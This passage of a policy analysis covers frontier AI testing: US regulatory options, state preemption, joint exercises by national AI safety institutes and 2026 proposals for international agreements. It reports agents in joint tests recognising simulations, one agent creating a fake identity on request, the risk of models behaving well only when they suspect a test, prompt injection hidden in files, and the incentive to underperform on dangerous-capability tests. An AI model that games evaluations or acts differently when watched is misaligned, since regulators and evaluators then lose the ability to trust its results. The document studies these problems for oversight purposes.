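Congress has several approaches to choose from, and they differ most in what happens after a bad test result. Suppose a developer finds before release that its new model doubles the rate at which novices complete a step in making a biological weapon.

- **Disclosure.** Under a federal version of SB 53, the developer would publish a summary of the finding. It could still release the model, unless its own framework ruled that out, and not every framework has conditions for halting deployment.
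- **Mandatory testing.** The government or an independent assessor would run the test and learn the result, but the developer would still decide.
- **Approval.** The developer could not release the model until it had reduced the risk to a level that a regulator accepted.

Anthropic's Frontier Model Transparency Framework, which the company proposed to legislators in 2025, belongs to the first group. It would apply only to the largest developers and require them to disclose their safety practices. They would not have to pass a government test before releasing a model. CSIS ranks it among the lightest of the nine texts it compared and was surprised that it does not require developers to protect model weights.

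OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models in 2023. Its position in September 2026 is between requiring tests and requiring approval. Lehane calls for mandatory national rules that apply only to the few frontier laboratories and include common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. He also wants governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, which goes well beyond disclosure. But he does not say whether a regulator could block the release of a model that fails to meet them, and he describes stopping unsafe work as something OpenAI does under its own framework.

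The strongest argument for requiring government approval before release is that some releases cannot be undone, especially when a developer publishes a model's weights, so a summary published on the day of release comes too late. But evaluations are still unreliable, and a government with too few expert staff might block safe models or approve dangerous ones. Requiring approval also gives developers a financial reason to score low on tests of dangerous capabilities, so the government could not rely on them to draw out those capabilities. Disclosure creates a weaker form of this incentive, because a company has less to explain if its tests find nothing.

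The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, falls between these options. It would bar companies from deploying advanced models unless they take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Failing the tests would not automatically bar a model from deployment.

### Whether federal law should override the states

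The Trump administration wants a light national law to replace state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation but dropped it. That December Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state laws. Trump cannot override state laws by executive order alone, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

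Lehane proposes the opposite order, which he calls "reverse federalism". States would adopt matching laws until they created a national baseline, and Congress would then write it into federal law. OpenAI has supported the laws in all three states. CSIS also thinks Congress should learn from the state laws before replacing them.

The dispute depends heavily on whether a federal law would set a minimum or a maximum. If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode all other state rules, companies would have one set of rules, but Illinois's audit requirement would be overridden before any audit took place. If Congress set a minimum, states could keep adding duties, and companies object to the patchwork of rules this creates. So far the differences between state laws are modest because legislators copied most of the text from one another. Incident-reporting deadlines differ, but a company can meet them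 all by following the shortest.

In September 2026 several frontier safety proposals were taking shape in Congress, and Lehane urged members to pass one before they adjourned. None had become law by 10 November, when the Carnegie study appeared. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

### The three dates

| Rule | Publication | First legal force | Cross-border reach |
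|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on frameworks | September 2023, the first company framework | 1 January 2026, in California | Not yet |
| Federal hacking tests | None, as the benchmarks are classified | None, as the tests are voluntary | Not yet |

California's SB 53 took effect about 27 months after Anthropic published the first company framework, and five months after the EU's duty to evaluate frontier models. New York matched its text to California's within six months of SB 53's signing, and Illinois enacted its version just over nine months after the signing. By comparison, the second state boiler law came four years after the first.

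Several leading developers are headquartered in California and publish their frameworks online, so people in any country can read the disclosures that SB 53 requires. No foreign government has yet adopted the state laws or the federal benchmarks.

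## Joint testing by national AI safety institutes

CAISI, the American federal testing body, also works with its counterparts abroad. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of AI safety institutes that has run three joint testing exercises since 2024. The network published its first common advice on how to run evaluations in July 2026. The advice is voluntary, and no member has to accept another's results.

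### From two institutes to ten members

Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, around the AI summit at Bletchley Park. On 1 April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding. They planned to align their scientific methods, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. The institutes also tested some models before release. In December 2024 they examined OpenAI's o1 and gave the company their findings before the launch, but they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to NIST. This division of work saved effort but did not show whether the two institutes would have reached the same result on the same test.

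CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) traces the wider network to a statement that governments signed in May 2024 at the Seoul summit, where companies also made their safety commitments. The statement set no specific goals. The network's ten members, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, first met in San Francisco that November. CEPA reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes, but in July 2026 the network still listed only the original ten members.

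The United States was the network's first chair. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists the members' priorities, including best practices for testing and common ways to interpret the results. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

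The American government has since described its aims in more political terms. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That aim would make it harder for the network to admit China, where several frontier developers are based.

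### Three exercises

| | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October to November 2024 | First results February 2025, report June 2025 | Report July 2025 |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models for leaks and fraud, two for hacking |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, a multilingual knowledge test | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm | 156 tasks per language on leaks and fraud, 119 hacking puzzles |
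| Languages | 14, in the knowledge test only | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |
| Institutes | American, British and Singaporean | Every member except the United States | Every member except the United States |

In the pilot, all three institutes showed Llama eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The US institute scored the model at 96.4% and the UK institute at 94.8%, but Singapore's first score was 89.9%. The institutes shared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning, and that their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

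The institutes also prompted the model differently on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, to see how much the prompts mattered. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. It got a score of 82.7 out of 100, while Singapore got 77.5 and Britain 73.3 with basic instructions. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model that scored at least 80, Llama would have needed them based on the American result but not the other two. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024) acknowledges that both tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models. The exercise was meant to compare methods, though, and the gaps are large for tests with known answers.

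In the language exercise, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages, so differences in software mattered less, and the difficulty was marking the answers. A separate AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people who spoke the language judged it too. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human and AI judges disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed because the AI judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway.

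Evaluators can also disagree because their countries' laws differ. Canadian staff who marked the Cantonese answers found that some prompts meant to test for copyright violations no longer worked. T.S. Eliot's poems, for example, have been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A shared test of intellectual property safeguards would therefore need questions or correct answers that vary by country. Tests involving instructions for making a pathogen would have less of this problem, because few governments would regard such instructions as acceptable.

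### Testing agents

AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, proved harder to test than chatbots. In the leaks and fraud tasks, an agent passed if it acted safely, for example by refusing to find a fake passport or by ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a file. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. One AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

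The pass rate reflected competence as well as safety. An agent that could not use the tools failed some of the harmless tasks, which could make it look unsafe. The Canadian team also noticed that the agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and suspected that they only looked safer because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

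The British institute led the hacking tests with the EU's AI Office and Australia. They gave two openly available models ten attempts at each puzzle, then changed one setting at a time:

- Removing a tool or rewording the prompt made no significant difference.
- Doubling the limit on the text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes.
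- Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, made one model worse and had little effect on the other.

These results are reassuring for a common standard, but Seah and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might make better use of a larger budget. Chance mattered more. In the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 39 on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 45. A laboratory that allowed only one attempt could therefore have recorded either a success or a failure on about half the set. The test software also had faults. The instructions for one puzzle directed agents to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

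Singapore and South Korea later ran a smaller joint exercise, which tested whether agents leaked sensitive data in 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival (Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, 2026). The two institutes agreed on the agent's main features.

### The first common advice

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is written for outside evaluators, such as firms that test models for businesses or governments. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's guidance on automated benchmarks, which came out in draft early that year, and refers readers to it for much of the detail. It also notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

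The document covers only automated tests, in which software or another AI model marks the answers, and assumes that evaluators use existing tests. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, uplift trials, tests of how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret results. Most of the evidence that developers use to decide whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release is therefore outside its scope.

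On comparability, the document says that evaluators should always mark different models' answers in the same way, but that how strictly they should standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. If they want to know what a model is capable of, a prompt that suits one model may lead them to badly underestimate another. Under this advice, the differences in how the pilot's software extracted answers would count as an error, but the differences in prompting on SQuAD could be legitimate if each institute explained its choices.

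Evaluators who adapt prompts to a model can also overstate its ability. The document therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use four for a first look, 150 to try out prompts and settings, and 46 for the final score. If the evaluator also tuned the prompt on those 46, it might work well only on them. Evaluators should also record the settings they tried and rejected, whether the model's safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran it.

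An outsider could use these records to check how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's ability, but the document, unlike the EU's Code, sets no minimum level of effort.

### Routes to a formal standard

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the institutes are well placed to help write standards because they have technical expertise, foreign contacts and the authority to bring people together. Britain's AI Security Institute took a step in that direction on 12 October 2026 with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which says the institute will work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but does not seek to mandate requirements.

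The institute may have little choice but to rely on companies' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that it cannot legally compel them to share their models. Its voluntary approach has given it early access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and a threat of regulation might put that access at risk.

The main route to a formal international standard is through ISO and the IEC, whose joint committee on AI is SC 42. In 2020 they published a technical report with guidelines on testing AI-based systems. In 2025 they published a technical specification on applying general software-testing standards to AI, part of the new ISO/IEC 42119 series. Other parts of the series, on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and on text-generating systems, were still in development that year. None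 of the published texts describes how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

An ISO standard could be adopted by Europe's standards bodies and would probably count as an international standard in a WTO dispute, unlike the network's advice, which comes from a closed group of ten members. The EU's AI Office, which belongs to the network, could still use the advice to help judge whether a developer's tests meet the EU Code's requirement for state-of-the-art methods.

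The Appia Foundation, launched in June 2026 and hosted by the non-profit Linux Foundation, works on a later stage. It plans to turn international standards and established frameworks into criteria that outside assessors can check. If a standard required "adequate" testing, for example, Appia might specify which records an assessor should ask to see. Specific criteria would make it harder for a company to pass an audit with vague documents. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* (2026) says the company helped found Appia because third-party checks of conformity are a "critical missing trust layer". But OpenAI is helping to set up the body that will write criteria for judging developers like itself, so the rigour of those criteria will depend partly on who else takes part.

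### Could the institutes accept each other's results?

CSIS argues that common definitions and procedures would let regulators measure safety the same way, even if each set a different threshold. A developer would not have to prove its model safe by a different method in each country. The chemicals agreement works much like this.

Frontier evaluations change much faster than rat studies. The institutes have agreed on advice for testing models with automated question sets, but developers increasingly sell agents, which are the network's next priority according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). An agreement to accept test results across borders would need a procedure for replacing tests almost as soon as it took effect.

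Nobody inspects AI evaluators the way national authorities inspect chemical laboratories, and the network's advice does not set up accreditation. The institutes came closest to such a check in the pilot, when they read each other's code and logs, but this was easy because the model and the questions were public.

The legal incentive for mutual recognition is also weak. Among the network's members, only the EU explicitly requires developers by law to evaluate frontier models, although South Korea requires them to assess risks. Recognition would therefore spare a developer that tests its model for the AI Office few compulsory tests elsewhere. The developer might still welcome recognition if voluntary testing by several institutes delayed a release.

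Secrecy would prevent full recognition in the areas that matter most to governments. The American hacking benchmarks are classified, and the British institute is better placed than Kenya's or Japan's to learn about them because Britain and the United States share intelligence. Evaluators also have reasons to withhold some unclassified material. In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), a post published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian institute favours openness about purposes and methods but would withhold dangerous biological or hacking data and successful jailbreaks.

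Unlike a chemical, a model may also recognise a test. In the English leaks and fraud tasks, the agents appeared to recognise a simulation at least seven times. One agent created a fake identity on request while remarking that people should use such simulations responsibly. The network advises evaluators to report such remarks, but warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, ten laboratories could all get the same falsely reassuring result. Agreement between laboratories is therefore weaker evidence for AI than for chemicals.

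### Is it too early for standards?

A standard written in 2024 around the pilot's maths problems would already have been nearly useless for telling strong models apart, yet it could have stayed in force for years, as old editions of boiler standards have. The institutes agree that the science is unfinished. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) says that the field has not yet agreed on best practice for evaluating AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them.

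One reply is to standardise the evaluation process before standardising the tests themselves. A process standard could require evaluators to state their aim in advance, keep full logs, run several attempts, report uncertainty and disclose how they drew out the model's abilities. These rules would remain useful when the test questions changed. Ziosi and colleagues make a related case for connecting established risk management standards with developers' frameworks, partly to help countries align their approaches. ISO publishes technical specifications for subjects that are still developing, and reviews them sooner than full standards.

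The history of chemical testing only partly supports starting with process standards. The FDA's laboratory rules, which mostly governed process, made invented data easier to detect, but OECD governments agreed to accept each other's data only from laboratories that also followed common test guidelines. A process standard for AI could similarly expose careless evaluations without showing regulators whether a carefully documented test was hard enough. Exposing careless work is a good reason to begin with process, but governments would probably need agreed tests before they could rely on each other's results.

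### The three dates

The network published its first best practice document in July 2026, 20 months after its first meeting. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dates the Australian edition to 24 July. By early December no law had made the document binding. It also lacked cross-border reach, since members do not have to follow it and China, which has its own institute, had no part in writing it.

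## Proposals of 2026 for an international agreement on frontier testing

During 2026, national leaders, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft all proposed agreements that would go further than the AI safety institutes' voluntary advice, but none had become binding law by early December. The most complete design is an academic plan from 2023 to certify countries and restrict trade with those that fail certification.

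| Proposal | Who would take on duties | What would enforce them | Through which body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum (July 2026) | Countries and companies that join | Loss of access to advanced models | A new forum led by the United States |
| Leaders' statement (September 2026) | Mainly developers | Left open | Possibly a new institution created by UN members |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | The governments and companies that signed | Only their own promises | The existing network of institutes |
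| Manchester Compact (planned for 2027) | G20 governments and, through them, developers | Left open | The G20 |
| Microsoft's framework (December 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models | National law | Each country's own testers |
| Certification of countries (2023) | Governments | Limits on trade with uncertified countries | A new international AI organisation |

### What governments have signed

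In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), dated 21 September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission called on companies to write safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards, make them verifiable and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. A 21st country had signed by the next day.

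The word "mandatory" appears only in the appeal to companies. One company cannot make tests compulsory for its competitors, and no leader promised to pass a law that would do so. Eight of the first 20 countries belong to the EU, where the law already requires developers to evaluate their frontier models. A binding rule would change more in countries such as Australia and Canada, which have no such law.

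The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the Dutch government's call (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so the signatories can regulate them only through access to signatory markets.

Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, along with six other countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI are not among the signatories. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026) commits those who signed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards. They will also publish their non-sensitive findings in one format. That could be useful, since institutes have given the same model different scores.

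The promises about outside testing are weaker. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives few outside evaluators access can continue to do so. Developers also promised to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, stages that the EU's AI Act may not cover.

### The Manchester Compact

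Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
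- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that no other government has yet agreed to the compact. Prime Minister Burnham wants international agreement before Britain passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

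The G20 cannot make law, and its members decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block the compact or insist on vague wording. But the G20 includes both countries, unlike the signatories in September and in Paris. It has also helped start binding rules before, by backing automatic exchange of tax data in 2013, although an American law had already pushed banks to build the systems for such exchange. The nearest equivalent of that law for frontier testing is the EU's duty to evaluate, which affects only developers that serve the European market.

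### What OpenAI and Microsoft propose

Altman set out his plan in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his description of a forum that would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". He cited aviation safety, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models.

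The penalty in this scheme is exclusion. If Brazil refused to join, its banks and hospitals might lose access to American models, just as a foreign bank that ignored FATCA lost 30% of its interest income from the United States. The threat would be weaker if Brazil could get most of what it needed from Chinese models that anyone can download. Washington could cut off foreign customers, as it did with Anthropic's models in June, but Brazil would have no similar way to punish an American developer that broke the rules. Altman said the forum could govern the laboratories themselves, which would require the American government to accept its decisions. Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, argued that the G7 countries should accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement is enforceable.

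Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) relies on national law. Governments would have to test the most advanced models before release, and could restrict a developer's computing power if a capability proved too dangerous. Countries would align their test specifications, evidence standards and qualifications for evaluators. They could then recognise each other's assessments "where requirements and methods are equivalent".

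A company that sells in several countries would repeat fewer tests, which helps explain Microsoft's interest. But as with chemicals, recognition doesn't reduce repeat testing until at least two governments require the test. Equivalence is also a hard condition to meet, and the American medicines regulator recognised European inspectors only after it stopped requiring it.

### Certifying countries

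Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. The system would work in four steps:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for the oversight of civilian AI.
2. Each government writes them into its law and supervises its own developers.
3. The organisation checks each government's oversight and certifies the country if it is good enough.
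4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

The organisation could certify only countries that impose these trade restrictions. Each new member would then make it more expensive for other countries to stay outside. The organisation would examine how governments supervise developers, much as the aviation agency ICAO audits countries' supervision of airlines, so company secrets would mostly stay with national regulators.

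Suppose a country loses its certificate because its regulator never checks developers' evaluations. Its carmakers use AI to design brakes, so certified countries refuse to import the cars, even if the brakes are safe. The carmakers have a strong reason to lobby for better AI regulation. The scheme is weakest at the border, because a customs officer cannot see whether a model helped design a brake and would have to trust the manufacturer's records. Chip exports are easier to control because only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

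The plan also needs large economies to join at the start. If the United States stayed outside, members would have to refuse American goods made with the help of AI, which could soon mean most American goods, and few governments would do that. An import ban would probably also break WTO rules unless members could justify it under an exception, such as the one for national security.

### Where the United States and China stand

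In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. China has been more favourable to new institutions, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither government had endorsed a binding international duty to test models before release.

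After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "under human control", while Donald Trump said he would leave regulation as it was (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). China later described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

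In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed on a matter separate from testing, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

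An exchange of testing methods between the United States and China would not bind either country, but it could matter more than a declaration signed by dozens of others. A joint American and British standard began the move toward international bank capital rules in 1987, but those two countries' regulators already trusted each other. The United States is unlikely to show China its classified hacking benchmarks, so any exchange would probably cover general procedure, or risks that both governments fear from third parties.

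### The comparison with nuclear inspections

The IAEA, which began work in 1957, publishes safety standards for reactors and other nuclear facilities, but these bind only the agency's own operations and the projects it assists. Many other governments adopt them, though they have no general duty to. A 1994 convention on nuclear safety requires its members to report to each other and answer questions, but it sets no penalty for poor answers.

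The agency's inspections have much more legal force because they are based on treaties. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons must sign agreements that let inspectors check their nuclear material. If a plant's records show 100 kg of plutonium and inspectors find only 90, the government has to explain the difference, because the missing 10 kg exceeds the 8 kg that the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

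An AI laboratory has no equivalent of nuclear material for inspectors to weigh. Someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. A government could count large clusters of chips, because they are expensive and use a lot of power, but the count would not show what a model can do. Inspectors can also miss what a government hides. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme despite accepting inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded in 1997 with a template agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to sign it. A developer could similarly submit one model for testing and keep a stronger one for its own use.

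The larger problem is that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China kept their weapons and have no duty under the treaty to accept inspections, although each has opened some civilian sites voluntarily. An AI agency built on the same terms would inspect countries that have no leading developers and exempt the two that have most of them.

The response to the Chernobyl accident may be a better precedent. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, which took effect in October. Reporting an accident requires much less agreement than deciding how to prevent one, so a treaty on reporting AI incidents could come well before one on testing.

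### Treaties that could carry a testing annex

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the most obvious candidate, because it already mentions testing. Governments adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and it had not reached that number by mid-2025.

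The convention calls for governments to require testing before a system's first use "where appropriate". Its purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would fit only loosely. Governments can choose how to apply the convention to private companies, and national security activities and most research on systems not yet in use are exempt. All parties must accept an amendment before it takes effect, so a single reluctant government could hold up an annex. Tacit acceptance prevents this under the shipping treaty. China did not take part in the negotiations.

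Weapons treaties include more of the countries that matter but cover fewer of the risks. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and a quick procedure for changing its technical annexes, but it could not easily cover cyberattacks or loss of control. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and talks on creating one collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

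The UN Security Council can bind every member without a new treaty. In 2004 it required all states to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. It could order them to require safety evaluations in the same way, but the United States and China can each veto such a resolution.

### Whether a country can act alone

On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models before release. He warned that Britain might regulate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He said that no single country could pass such a law, and that rules are of little use without anyone to apply them to. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created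 a new regulator.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The day before, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for independent testing before release to become an established requirement, comparing it with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), she contrasted the more than £2 trillion spent on AI worldwide each year with the institute's £80 million.

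Recent experience supports parts of both positions. American developers have stayed in the EU since enforcement began in August, but the EU has more than six times Britain's population, and a company would lose much less by leaving Britain. But Britain could accept evaluations that developers already carry out for the EU, which would give them little reason to leave. Reynolds, in arguing that there would be nobody to regulate, also overlooks Google DeepMind, which is based in London, although its parent company is American.

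The institute's early access is more fragile because companies grant it voluntarily, but avoiding regulation does not secure it. Washington blocked British officials from testing advanced American models even though Britain had no law on frontier AI. The White House reversed that decision in October, as Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Reynolds has identified a real weakness, but that weakness is Britain's dependence on another government, which would remain without a testing law. Acting with several other countries would help more, since a developer or a government would lose more by cutting off all of them.

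### The three dates

Trager and colleagues published their plan in August 2023, shortly before the first company framework. The first leaders' statement calling for mandatory testing was issued on 21 September 2026. By early December, no international agreement requiring frontier models to undergo testing had legal force. The IAEA published its first inspection rules in 1961, and the treaty that made inspections compulsory for its members without nuclear weapons took effect nine years later.
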